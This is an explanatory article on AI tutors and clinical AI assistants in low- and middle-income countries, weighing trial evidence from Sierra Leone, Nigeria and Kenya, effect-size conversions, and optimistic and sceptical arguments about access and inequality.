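# AI tutors and health assistants in low- and middle-income countries: access, effectiveness and effects on development

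## Teacher and clinician shortages, and how AI programmes are tested

AI tutors explain school subjects to students, and AI health assistants give medical advice to health workers and patients. Most recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and answers questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini also run on LLMs. Governments, charities and technology companies are trying these programs in low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income line), where teachers and clinicians are scarce. Researchers disagree about whether the programs can reach poor people and help them. Much of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

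### The two shortages

In 2022 the World Bank estimated that 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a text suited to their age. The Bank has not lowered the figure since; *What happens when communities help children acquire foundational skills?* (Nannyonjo, 2026) gives "more than 70%". The Bank calls this learning poverty. Its *Learning Poverty Measure* (2021) adds the share of children who are out of school, all of whom count as unable to read, to the share who attend but fall below a minimum reading level. If 10% of children were out of school and 60% of pupils read below that level, learning poverty would be 10% plus 60% of the remaining 90%, or 64%.

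The global figure is approximate because it uses regional averages for countries without data. It also counts a child who just misses the reading level the same as one who knows no letters. The poorest regions do much worse than the average. In 2019, before the pandemic, BusinessDay reported that the Bank put the share for sub-Saharan Africa at nearly 90%.

Most of these children are in school, so the teaching they receive there matters. *How Is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) describes large classes, few qualified teachers and students at widely different levels taught together, which leaves teachers little chance to help anyone individually. In Sierra Leone, for example, the government began in 2018 to spend over a fifth of its budget on removing school fees, and enrolment surged. Qualified teachers remain scarce, especially in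 the countryside, and fewer than two-thirds of students finish junior secondary school, according to *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026), the report of an AI tutoring trial in the country.

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, therefore provide much of Kenya's primary care. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) cites a projected worldwide shortfall of roughly 10 million health workers by 2030.

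More staff would solve only part of the problem. According to Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. These patients received care, but it was not good enough. An AI tool might therefore help by giving advice where no clinician is available or by improving the decisions of the clinicians already there.

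### Which countries are low-income

"Low- and middle-income" covers a very wide range. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the limits as a national income of $1,175 or less per person for a low-income country and more than $14,375 for a high-income one. Of the countries with notable AI trials or programmes in schools and clinics:

- Sierra Leone, Rwanda, Uganda and Malawi are low-income.
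- Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Pakistan and India are lower-middle-income.
- Türkiye is upper-middle-income.

The World Bank's list for the previous year had them in the same groups. Six other countries moved up in July 2026 and none moved down. The labels are somewhat arbitrary near the cutoffs between groups. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person. The grouping still matters for interpreting the evidence, because a result from a network of clinics in and around Nairobi is weak evidence about a rural clinic in Malawi.

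### The tools and who uses them

The main kinds of AI product used in schools and clinics differ in who types the question and who acts on the answer.

| Tool | Main user | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Anyone | Answers whatever the user asks, often with a finished solution |
| Tutor chatbot | Student, alone or in class | Leads the student through a problem with questions and hints |
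| Adaptive practice software | Student | Picks the next exercise from the student's earlier answers |
| Clinical decision support | Health worker | Reads the patient's record and suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments |
| Patient advice line | Patient or parent | Answers health questions by phone or message and advises when to seek care |
| Scan-reading software | Health worker | Marks likely signs of disease on an X-ray or other image |

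A general chatbot and a tutor chatbot may run on the same LLM with different instructions. In the Sierra Leone trial, students used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini. By Google & Fab AI's count, about 76% of its messages used questions to lead students towards the next step, and about 2% gave the solution outright.

Adaptive practice software predates today's chatbots and need not include an LLM. According to a 2022 UNICEF review cited by Adam and Lester, 28 of 40 such products used some AI technique. Several have good trial results, but because this software picks exercises, those results are only indirect evidence that a chatbot would work. Similarly, most software that reads medical scans was trained on labelled images, and its accuracy in detecting disease is weak evidence of the quality of a chatbot's medical advice.

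### How a trial isolates the effect

Students who choose to use an AI tutor are probably more motivated, or richer, than those who do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix the tutor's effects with differences that existed beforehand. A randomised trial avoids this by using a lottery to decide which people or groups receive a programme. Later differences between those who received it and those who did not can then be attributed to the programme, within a margin of error due to chance.

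Many trials in schools and clinics are cluster-randomised, meaning they randomly assign whole groups rather than individuals. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the AI lessons for a full class, so the researchers randomised 48 mathematics classrooms. In the Kenyan trial of decision support, Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers. A clinician who had the AI for only some patients would apply what they learned from it to the others, making the AI's effect harder to measure.

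Clustering makes estimates less precise because students in one classroom share a teacher and tend to resemble one another. The 1,763 students in Sierra Leone therefore provided much less information than the same number from separate classrooms would have. The average gain was 0.258 standard deviations (a unit explained below), but the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.027 to 0.488, or from almost no gain to a very large one.

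The 0.258 is an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over all students in the classrooms assigned the tutor by lottery, including those who missed sessions. Google & Fab AI also report an effect of 0.380 for students who completed the intended twelve hours. About 69% of students did so, and 0.258 divided by 0.69 is 0.37, close to the published figure. This calculation assumes that students with fewer than twelve hours gained nothing, so it probably overstates the effect of the full course somewhat. The intention-to-treat figure is the better guide for a ministry deciding whether to buy a programme, because students outside a trial also miss lessons.

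Neither figure measures the effect of the chatbot alone. The programme assigned by lottery in Sierra Leone combined Gemini with tablets or computers, structured lessons and work in pairs, and a monitor at each school kept the devices charged. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone cannot explain the result. The report on a World Bank trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria also states that its result reflects a full package and that the chatbot's share cannot be isolated.

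### Standard deviations and years of schooling

Test scores have no natural unit, so researchers report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.258 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

The Sierra Leone result is large compared with most results from education trials in low- and middle-income countries. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, collected the results of 96 randomised trials that measured learning in these countries. The median effect was 0.10 SD overall, 0.14 for reading and 0.07 for mathematics. A quarter of all the estimates were above 0.23 and a tenth were above 0.45. Among the mathematics estimates, the Sierra Leone result would fall between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

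Smaller trials tend to report larger effects. The median effect was 0.23 SD in trials with at most 732 students and 0.06 SD in those with more than 4,974. This may be because pilots are easier to run well than national programmes, or because small studies with weak results go unpublished. The Sierra Leone gain is less remarkable when compared with trials of similar size, where it falls somewhere between the 60th and 70th percentiles.

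Standard deviations mean little to most people, so reports often convert them into years of schooling. Google & Fab AI turn 0.258 SD into "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning progress". The numbers behind such conversions come from Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, who used reading tests of urban adults in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. They compared adults who had completed different numbers of school years and found that each additional year went with a score 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher, depending on the method. The rest is division:

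- 0.258 ÷ 0.21 = 1.2 years
- 0.258 ÷ 0.15 = 1.7 years

The number of school years a gain equals depends heavily on how much students learn in a typical year. In Finland, by the same kind of estimate, a year adds about 0.3 SD, so the Sierra Leone gain would equal slightly less than 0.9 years there. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes the gain in Nigeria, about 0.3 SD, as "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". That gain equals two years if a school year adds 0.15 SD, 1.4 years if it adds 0.21 SD, and one year at the Finnish rate. The students learned the same amount in all three cases, so the World Bank's figure reflects how little a typical school year adds as much as how much the students learned with the tutor.

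There are other reasons to treat the conversion as rough. It applies adults' reading scores to teenagers' mathematics. Scores also probably vary more among adults with one to twelve years of schooling than among pupils within a grade or two. If so, an SD in a classroom trial represents less learning than an SD in the adult data, and the conversion overstates the years of schooling gained. Evans and Yuan warn that some gains fade after a programme ends. The estimate for Sierra Leone is also imprecise, and its confidence interval converts to a range from about a tenth of a year to more than three years.

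*The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines a further weakness in comparisons between trials. Where most children score zero, the spread of scores is tiny, so a small improvement becomes a large number of SDs. Across the studies in the paper's data, one extra word read per minute equalled anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD. The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?* compares two programmes for beginning readers. One in Nigeria reported 0.42 SD for a gain of a third of a word per minute, while one in Colombia reported 0.17 SD for a gain of five words per minute. The researchers propose publishing the raw gain next to the SD.

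Measured effects also depend on who writes the test. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026) pools 32 education studies and finds effects about 0.14 SD larger on tests made by the researchers than on independent ones. That gap is bigger than the median effect of a whole programme. Google's trial of its own product, Gemini, in Sierra Leone had a real safeguard, because an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

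### Better notes, better decisions, better health

Tutoring trials usually end by testing what students know. Trials of health tools may measure whether an LLM answers written cases correctly, whether clinicians who use it keep better notes, whether they prescribe and refer better, or whether their patients recover. Each of these outcomes is closer to what patients care about than the one before, but an improvement in one may not lead to an improvement in the next. For example, health workers often know the right treatment but do not give it, which researchers call the know-do gap.

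The Kenyan trial measured several of these steps. Experts rated the notes of clinical officers with AI support as more complete, and the diagnoses and treatment plans in them as more appropriate. AI support did not detectably change prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs, or treatment failure, a composite of bad events within 14 days of the visit that experts judged case by case.

Effects on health outcomes are also harder for a trial to detect. Only about 2% of the Kenyan patients had a treatment failure, so the trial had fewer than 200 failures to compare among more than 9,000 patients. The confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit but could not rule out a useful one.

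Accuracy scores avoid this problem because they are cheap and quick to collect, but they leave out most of what happens in a clinic. Brey and colleagues point out that a tool might raise them and still lengthen consultations or cause unnecessary hospital referrals. They want trials under routine conditions that measure consultation length and referrals as well as outcomes, and that report safety results separately by region, language and gender.

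## The case that AI can widen access to teaching and medical advice

The optimistic case starts from the shortages of teachers and clinicians. Put as strongly as its supporters would put it, the argument runs:

1. Expert help works. Students learn more with a good tutor, and patients do better with a competent clinician.
2. Poor people lack this help because experts are scarce, and training more of them is slow and expensive.
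3. AI can now supply much of what an expert supplies, such as explanations, feedback, diagnoses and treatment advice.
4. Once a company has built a model, one more answer costs almost nothing.
5. Phones are already widespread, so the answers can reach people without a new network of schools and clinics.
6. Access to expert help can therefore spread faster than countries can train teachers and doctors.

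Bill Gates (2026) writes in *Expanding access to health care through AI* that Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends about four. He writes that closing the gap would take 180 years at the current pace, and 18 years even at ten times that pace. Schools face a similar limit. Lilach Mollick, who works on AI in education, told the podcast Edtech Insiders that much of the education system reflects what one teacher can do for many students, and that AI might give everyone a tutor.

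Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, predicts that the price of AI will eventually fall close to that of the electricity it uses. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) reports his figure of 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query. At 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 1,000 queries would cost about 7 cents. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to cut costs. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, which brings in more users and revenue.

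Running a programme costs far more than generating the AI's answers, however. Bill Gates reports that his foundation and OpenAI have committed $50 million to Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That is about $50,000 per clinic.

Phones are the main precedent for AI spreading quickly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out that phones reached sub-Saharan Africa quickly through ordinary markets, without charity.

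Some optimists add that poor users get the same quality as rich ones. The business professor Ethan Mollick said in a 2023 Knowledge at Wharton interview, *How Does AI Impact Education?*, that Goldman Sachs had no better model than "every kid in Uganda and Sri Lanka". This was true because Microsoft was giving away GPT-4, then the leading model, through its search engine. Mollick also said that the free version of ChatGPT was much worse than the paid one, so equal quality depended on what companies chose to give away. In a 2025 essay republished by XSkill, he wrote that GPT-5 chose automatically between stronger and weaker models, so one user might get a very smart answer and another a bad one.

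### AI where no professional is present

Some supporters make the strong claim that AI can serve people directly where there is no teacher or clinician. The investor Vinod Khosla writes in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) that AI can provide "near free AI tutors to every child on the planet" and physician expertise to everyone at a similarly low cost. Quartz reports that he expects near-free doctors within 10 to 15 years, though full adoption might take 20 to 25.

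Gates said much the same on US television in February 2025, predicting that great medical advice and tutoring would become "free, commonplace" over the next decade (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI will end scarcity of medical expertise, Bill Gates says*). He presented this as a solution to the lack of doctors, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki made it one of OpenAI's three main goals to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

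Amodei is also an optimist, but his essay gives little direct support to the claim that AI can widen access to teaching and medical advice. Its section on poor countries is mostly about distributing new cures and speeding up economic growth, and it does not discuss AI tutors or AI doctors. According to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026), he later made the broader claim, at a summit in February 2026, that AI's benefits are more pronounced in the Global South than anywhere else.

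None of these people thinks technology alone is enough. When Elon Musk predicted in July 2026 that money would not matter in 2036, Khosla replied that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei warns that plans for poor countries must account for corruption and weak institutions. Altman and Pachocki write that broad benefits "will not happen automatically". They compare AI to the electrification of rural America, which they acknowledge was gradual and uneven.

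The strong version of the case requires only that AI improve on the help people already have, not that it match a doctor. A mother in a village without a clinic might otherwise ask a neighbour or wait, so even mediocre advice could help her. But bad advice can be worse than none if it falsely reassures her and delays a trip to hospital, and good advice does little if she cannot get the medicine.

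A student working alone runs a smaller risk from a wrong answer, but has to keep studying with nobody checking. Zoubin Ghahramani (2026) writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that only about 5% of students typically use voluntary educational software as much as intended. In the teacher-led classes in Google's trial, 69% of students did.

### AI alongside teachers and health workers

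The moderate version of this case is that AI helps in schools and clinics that already have staff. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria* describes a programme of this kind, in which 800 secondary students attended after-school English classes in computer labs. The teacher introduced the week's topic and gave students a first prompt to type into Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot. The teacher then went round suggesting further prompts as they worked, and ended the class with a short discussion. The World Bank team says that success depends on the teachers, reliable power and internet, and continued monitoring.

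Ghahramani similarly describes Gemini as extending teachers' reach in Sierra Leone rather than replacing them. Teachers set the objectives and led class discussions. Some also used Gemini to prepare lessons and found new ways to explain familiar topics such as fractions.

In health, the equivalent is software that helps a nurse or clinical officer with patients they are already seeing. The Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* lists patient intake, triage (deciding who needs care most urgently) and follow-up as possible uses. Chukwudi Okolue, a pharmacist who trained in Nigeria, extends the idea to places with a health worker but no specialist. In *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026), he writes that AI will not "magically conjure more doctors" but can make less specialised workers more accurate. Because LLMs sometimes state false things confidently, he wants them to support clinicians'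 decisions, not replace clinicians.

The AI companies' programmes in Africa are more moderate than their leaders' predictions. Horizon1000 starts with clinics, and Gates says its tools will "support health workers, not replace them", less than a year after he predicted free medical advice for all. Anthropic has a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government, under which it will support the health ministry's plans on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. The programmes need not contradict the predictions, because they use current tools and the predictions are mostly about the 2030s. For the same reason, their success would be only indirect evidence for the strong version of the case.

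Evidence from older software gives some reason to prefer the moderate version in education. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports consistent gains when schools used learning software to complement teaching, especially among weaker students, but mixed results when they used it to replace teaching. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, which might do better alone than the older software because they can respond to any question, or worse because they can give a student the solution.

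Optimists disagree even about the result from Nigeria. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took it as evidence that AI can democratise education. Ethan Mollick stressed that the pilot was short and limited in scope, and that the teachers were probably crucial, according to The Decoder's *AI tutoring helps Nigerian students gain two years of learning*. In *The Future of Education in a World of AI*, Mollick predicts that AI tutoring will be excellent, "but not a replacement for classrooms".

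The moderate version is easier to believe, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If each tool needs a teacher or nurse beside it, AI cannot extend access to places that have neither. It could still improve the help that each professional gives, or let each one serve more people. But there are limits to how many more people each can serve. For Rwanda to match the WHO's recommended staffing level through productivity alone, each health worker would have to do the work of four.

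### How much tutoring helps

In education, the best-known support for the first premise comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed in 1984 that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations (or two "sigma") higher than students in ordinary classes. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to the top 2% (Belshaw, 2023, *Using AI to help solve Bloom's Two Sigma Problem*). The "two sigma problem" was that no school system could afford a tutor for every child. The World Bank team begins its account of the Nigerian programme with Bloom, and argues that LLMs now give many countries a chance to reach his ideal.

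Later studies found that tutoring works, but with much smaller effects than Bloom claimed. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the average across replications at about 0.5 SD, which is about a quarter of Bloom's figure and would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. The post still calls tutoring the best teaching method known, and an effect of 0.5 SD would be larger than nine-tenths of the estimates that Evans and Yuan collected from trials in low- and middle-income countries.

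An AI tutor half as effective as a human tutor would produce a gain of 1 SD if Bloom were right, but only 0.25 SD if the later average is right. The gains in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, 0.26 and about 0.3 SD, are close to the lower number. The comparison is rough because the tests and students differed and both programmes included much more than a chatbot.

Research on human tutors also cannot show that AI tutoring has the same effects. A human tutor can notice that a child is bored or has stopped coming, and the child may work harder to please someone they know. If much of the benefit comes from that relationship, a chatbot that explains things well will provide only part of it.

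### Deaths among patients who reached care

In health, the first premise needs a qualification, because about 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached care. Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) estimated this from data on 61 conditions in 137 countries in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*. For each condition, they compared the share of patients who died with the share in countries with strong health systems. The reference group was 23 high-income countries, according to *Excess Cardiovascular Mortality in Latvia*, which adapts the method. The researchers counted the extra deaths as ones that good care could have averted, then divided them between people who had used the health system and people who had not.

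Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Investments in health systems needed to reduce preventable deaths* puts preventable deaths at about 8.6 million a year. Of these, 5 million (58%) were due to poor care and 3.6 million to lack of access. Margaret Kruk told KPBS (2018) that global health had long pushed for access "without really thinking about what happens when people get to the clinic".

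These numbers help explain why many AI projects aim to improve the quality of care. A tool that improved decisions in clinics and hospitals could help some of the 5 million, who already reach care. The strong version is aimed more at the other 3.6 million, who are harder to help with advice alone because many would still need a drug, a blood transfusion or an operation that nobody nearby can provide.

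The 5 million deaths from poor care are an upper limit on how many deaths better advice in clinics could prevent, and the real number is probably much lower. The figure is a modelled estimate, and poor care includes much more than wrong decisions. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health gives examples such as health workers who cannot diagnose the condition or who spend too little time with the patient. Software might help with the diagnosis, but it could take up more of the consultation. It cannot replace missing medicines, and the study includes road injuries, many of which require surgery. The estimate probably also includes patients who arrived too late, since the method compares death rates and does not examine what went wrong in each case.

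### What each version predicts

The two versions lead to different expectations:

| Question | If AI can serve people directly | If AI mainly helps professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Where do gains appear? | Also among people who use it alone | Mostly in supervised classes and staffed clinics |
| Who keeps using it? | People with no teacher or clinician, without reminders | People whose school or clinic makes it part of the routine |
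| Where are gains largest? | Where professionals are scarcest | Where staff have the time and supplies to act on the advice |
| How fast does it spread? | About as fast as phones and cheap data | About as fast as governments can equip sites and train staff |

Trials without close supervision are the best test of the strong version of this case. That version would be much weaker if students left alone with a chatbot learned nothing or became dependent on it, or if patients who consulted one sought care too late. A good result from a supervised classroom would not offset such findings, because the teacher may have been essential to it.

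The moderate version of the case could also turn out to be wrong. If students with the same teachers and the same extra hours learned as much without AI, the gains would be due to the extra teaching rather than the AI. The case for AI in clinics would be in doubt if large trials kept finding better notes and treatment plans but no improvement in patients' health.

Some supporters also give dates for when access will widen. Horizon1000 is due to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, although that target does not measure how many patients recover. Okolue predicts that by 2030 a child in a village outside Kisumu in Kenya or Kumasi in Ghana will not have to travel 200 kilometres to learn whether a cough is tuberculosis, because a community health worker with a $120 smartphone and an LLM will provide the answer in minutes. Khosla predicts near-free doctors for everyone in the mid-to-late 2030s.

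## The case for doubt: weak institutions and unequal gains

Sceptics make two arguments. The first is that poor schools and clinics seldom lack advice, so AI will do little for them. The second is that AI may be very useful, but most of the gains will go to people and countries that are already ahead.

### Technology as an amplifier

The best-known version of the first argument comes from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft's research lab in India. Toyama (2011) argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology multiplies what people and institutions are already able and willing to do, rather than adding a fixed benefit wherever it is used.

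Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a good school teaches its students 10 units of material a year and a bad school teaches 2. A tool that added 3 units at every school would more than double what the bad school teaches. A tool that raised each school's results by half would add 5 units at the good school, 1 at the bad one and none at a school that taught nothing.

Toyama gives three reasons why the better-off get more from technology:

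- **Access.** Devices cost money to buy, run and repair, and companies design them for customers who can pay.
- **Capacity.** If a researcher and a poor farmer each had a day and a connected computer to raise money for charity, the researcher would raise more, thanks to education and contacts.
- **Motivation.** Most people use technology mainly for entertainment. Those who have rarely seen effort pay off have less reason to study with it.

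His main example is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages. Supporters expected telecentres to bring distance learning and telemedicine. One in south India helped a farmer save his okra crop by connecting him to an expert over video. But most could not cover their running costs of over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. Those that did well almost always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

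Toyama therefore advises using technology to support institutions that already work. This advice fits the moderate version of the optimistic case, at least in well-run schools and clinics, but contradicts the strong version, in which AI makes up for missing professionals.

The theory is hard to test, because almost any success can be explained afterwards by saying that the people involved were capable. A fair test would measure capacity before the technology arrived and check whether it predicted who gained. J-PAL found that when schools used learning software alongside teaching, it often helped weaker students most, which counts against a strict version of the theory. *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, objects instead that most projects fail even in Silicon Valley and that a few big successes can outweigh many failures.

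### What health workers know and what they do

If health workers already know more than they put into practice, more knowledge may change little. *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care* (Das, Kwan and colleagues, 2015) tested for this know-do gap in Delhi. The researchers trained healthy local people to visit clinics and describe symptoms of tuberculosis (TB). Because they had written each patient's story, they knew the right care for each case. The providers, who ranged from qualified doctors to people with little or no training, did not know which patients were part of the study and detected only about 5% of them.

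The disguised patients made 250 visits. The average consultation lasted six minutes and covered 35% of the essential questions and examinations. Providers managed the case correctly in 21% of visits.

Some weeks later, interviewers described a textbook case to the same providers, making clear that the patient was hypothetical. The providers chose a chest X-ray or a test of coughed-up mucus 62 percentage points more often than they had with the disguised patients, according to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019). Similar research in rural China found a gap of 47 points.

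Many providers gave antibiotics on a patient's first visit instead of ordering a TB test, and some gave steroids, which can hide TB. Daniels and colleagues argue that these providers were therefore not simply waiting to see whether the cough cleared up, which might be reasonable in polluted cities, where coughs are common. However, real patients may refuse to pay for a test, which providers don't have to consider when they recommend one for an imaginary patient. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what providers think patients will accept.

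Other studies suggest that incentives and beliefs explain much of the gap:

- **Effort.** Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, describe a study in rural India in which the same doctors managed the same cases better in their private clinics than in their public ones.
- **Money.** In a Chinese experiment that Kwan and colleagues also describe, disguised patients complained of a viral sore throat, which antibiotics do not cure. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits when they could profit from the sale, but in 14% when the patient planned to buy medicines elsewhere.
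- **Beliefs about patients.** Wagner (2024), in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea*, reports on experiments in India with oral rehydration salts, a standard treatment for child diarrhoea that providers often fail to give. The belief that patients did not want the salts explained an estimated 42% of the shortfall. Financial incentives explained 5%.

An AI tool that only tells a doctor the right treatment would not remove any of these causes.

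Kwan and colleagues compared busy and quiet days at the same clinics in Nairobi and found no relationship between how many people were waiting and how many questions clinicians asked the disguised patients. This suggests that using AI to reduce clinicians' workload may not lead them to ask more questions.

The argument is weaker for health workers with less training. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* found that about 36% of the Ethiopian health extension workers it studied had good knowledge of the signs of pneumonia, and 20% checked for them. If every worker had done what they knew, the share checking would have risen only to 36%. Most of these workers needed more knowledge, which an AI tool might provide.

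### Missing staff, supplies and basic skills

Advice also does little when a clinic lacks the staff or supplies to act on it. A decision-support tool cannot help a patient when the nurse is absent, and a recommendation to run a test is useless if the clinic does not have the test. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* lists scarce diagnostics and little supervision among the usual conditions of primary care.

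Supplies matter more for some treatments than for others. Wagner attributes only 6% of the shortfall in rehydration salts to clinics and pharmacies running out. But the salts are cheap and easy to store, so shortages probably matter more for laboratory tests, oxygen and blood.

Schools have similar problems. EdTech Hub's *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers Roles in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026) lists overcrowded classrooms, too few materials and poor training. Lessons may also be too advanced, because most ten-year-olds in these countries cannot read a simple text and many classes assume they can. A teacher who uses AI to prepare a better version of the same lesson will not help these children much. An AI tutor could go back to the basics, but a child who cannot read will struggle to use a text chatbot alone.

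### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Nicholas Negroponte founded One Laptop per Child to give children in poor countries rugged, inexpensive computers. Peru's government began handing them out in rural primary schools in 2009, which allowed researchers to run a large randomised trial.

Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 schools 15 months into a programme that raised the number of computers from about one for every eight students to more than one each. Students used computers much more, but the researchers found no effect on their mathematics or language scores.

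Because benefits might have taken longer to appear, *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools through ten years of official records. It found no significant effect on academic performance, primary or secondary school completion, or university enrolment, and some evidence that the programme slowed students' progress from grade to grade. An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), reported that the programme reduced school completion, but the published version does not.

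These results are strong evidence that giving students computers is not enough, but weaker evidence about AI tutors, because the laptops could not answer questions or explain mistakes. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* notes that technology has improved results in other developing countries, often through structured programmes that combined guided learning with extra teaching time. The Nigerian after-school programme with Copilot was of this kind.

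### Can an LLM prompt people to act?

Optimists reply that an LLM can not only supply facts but also remind a health worker to order a test while the patient is still in the room. The reminder might help a provider who knows about TB but does not think of it during a six-minute consultation.

The TB research offers some support. In Mumbai and Patna, some disguised patients carried a positive test result that they said they could not interpret. Daniels and colleagues found that this result made providers more likely to order TB tests, even though acting on it could cost them money. Kwan and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in which training helped informal providers in India manage more cases correctly, although they gave just as many unnecessary medicines.

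In Wagner's experiments, providers prescribed rehydration salts 27 percentage points more often when patients said they wanted them. An AI advice line that encouraged parents to ask for the salts might therefore change treatment more than software that advised providers to prescribe them.

Kwan and colleagues found that a programme in Bihar, India, that combined telemedicine with a network of franchised clinics did not improve the treatment of childhood illness. AI reminders depend on what the health worker records. If a provider asks only a third of the essential questions, the software has little information to use unless it gets the provider to ask the rest. In the Kenyan trial, notes and treatment plans improved, but prescriptions for antibiotics and malaria drugs did not detectably change.

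The other reply is that past software could not hold a conversation. Telecentre users had to read, know what to search for and often understand a European language. An LLM can make sense of a vague question, ask for details and explain the answer in simpler words. With speech, it might also help people who cannot read. These abilities would reduce the skill people need to benefit, which answers part of Toyama's argument, but they would not give a tired student a reason to study.

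Some optimists think the need is too urgent to wait for more certainty. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) argues that training more doctors and nurses will not close the gap in care for decades, if ever. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical*, predicts that withholding AI will soon be as indefensible as withholding any other life-saving treatment. This prediction assumes that AI will save lives in these health systems, which sceptics dispute. Less than two months later, Vota (2026), in *An African AI EduTech Moment*, warned that AI projects in African schools were about to repeat the mistakes of earlier technology projects.

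### Why those already ahead may gain more

The second argument does not require AI to fail in poor countries. It could help everyone and still help rich people more.

*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), warns that AI could make some countries much richer than the rest, as industrialization did in the 19th century. The report notes that two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries.

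In the presentation *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for the region, says that poorer countries are less able than richer ones to use AI to improve health, skills and government services, and more vulnerable to its harms because they have less money to retrain workers who lose their jobs.

Gains can also be unequal between people within a country. To use a chatbot, people need a device, a connection and usually the ability to read, and those who lack one often lack the others. In a January 2026 article on the report, UNDP says about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. South Asian women are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

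Equal access might not produce equal gains either. Toyama cites a 1970 hypothesis by Phillip Tichenor and colleagues that public information campaigns widen knowledge gaps because educated people absorb more of the information. AI tutoring may follow the same pattern. In the Nigerian trial, students who started with better results gained more.

Language also widens the gap. Toyama describes a vicious circle in which companies do not design products for people who do not buy them, and those people do not buy because the products do not suit them. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) points out that an LLM must both understand people's language and run on the hardware they have. These aims can conflict because a model that handles many languages well may be too large for a cheap phone.

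Phones reached poor countries quickly, but a technology that arrives quickly may not benefit everyone equally. Schellekens cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that over the past two centuries the delays before technologies reach countries have shrunk, while differences between countries in how much people use them have grown.

### Dependence on foreign companies

A related worry is who owns the models and the data. Schellekens warns that countries with weak regulators may come to rely on foreign "black box" systems they cannot audit. A health ministry that built its clinics' software around one company's model would have little bargaining power if the company raised its prices or withdrew the product. At the launch of the UNDP report, the technology reporter Katie Silver said that models trained in the West may fit other cultures badly and become "structurally embedded"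 in national systems (UNDP, *Experts call for people-first AI strategies*).

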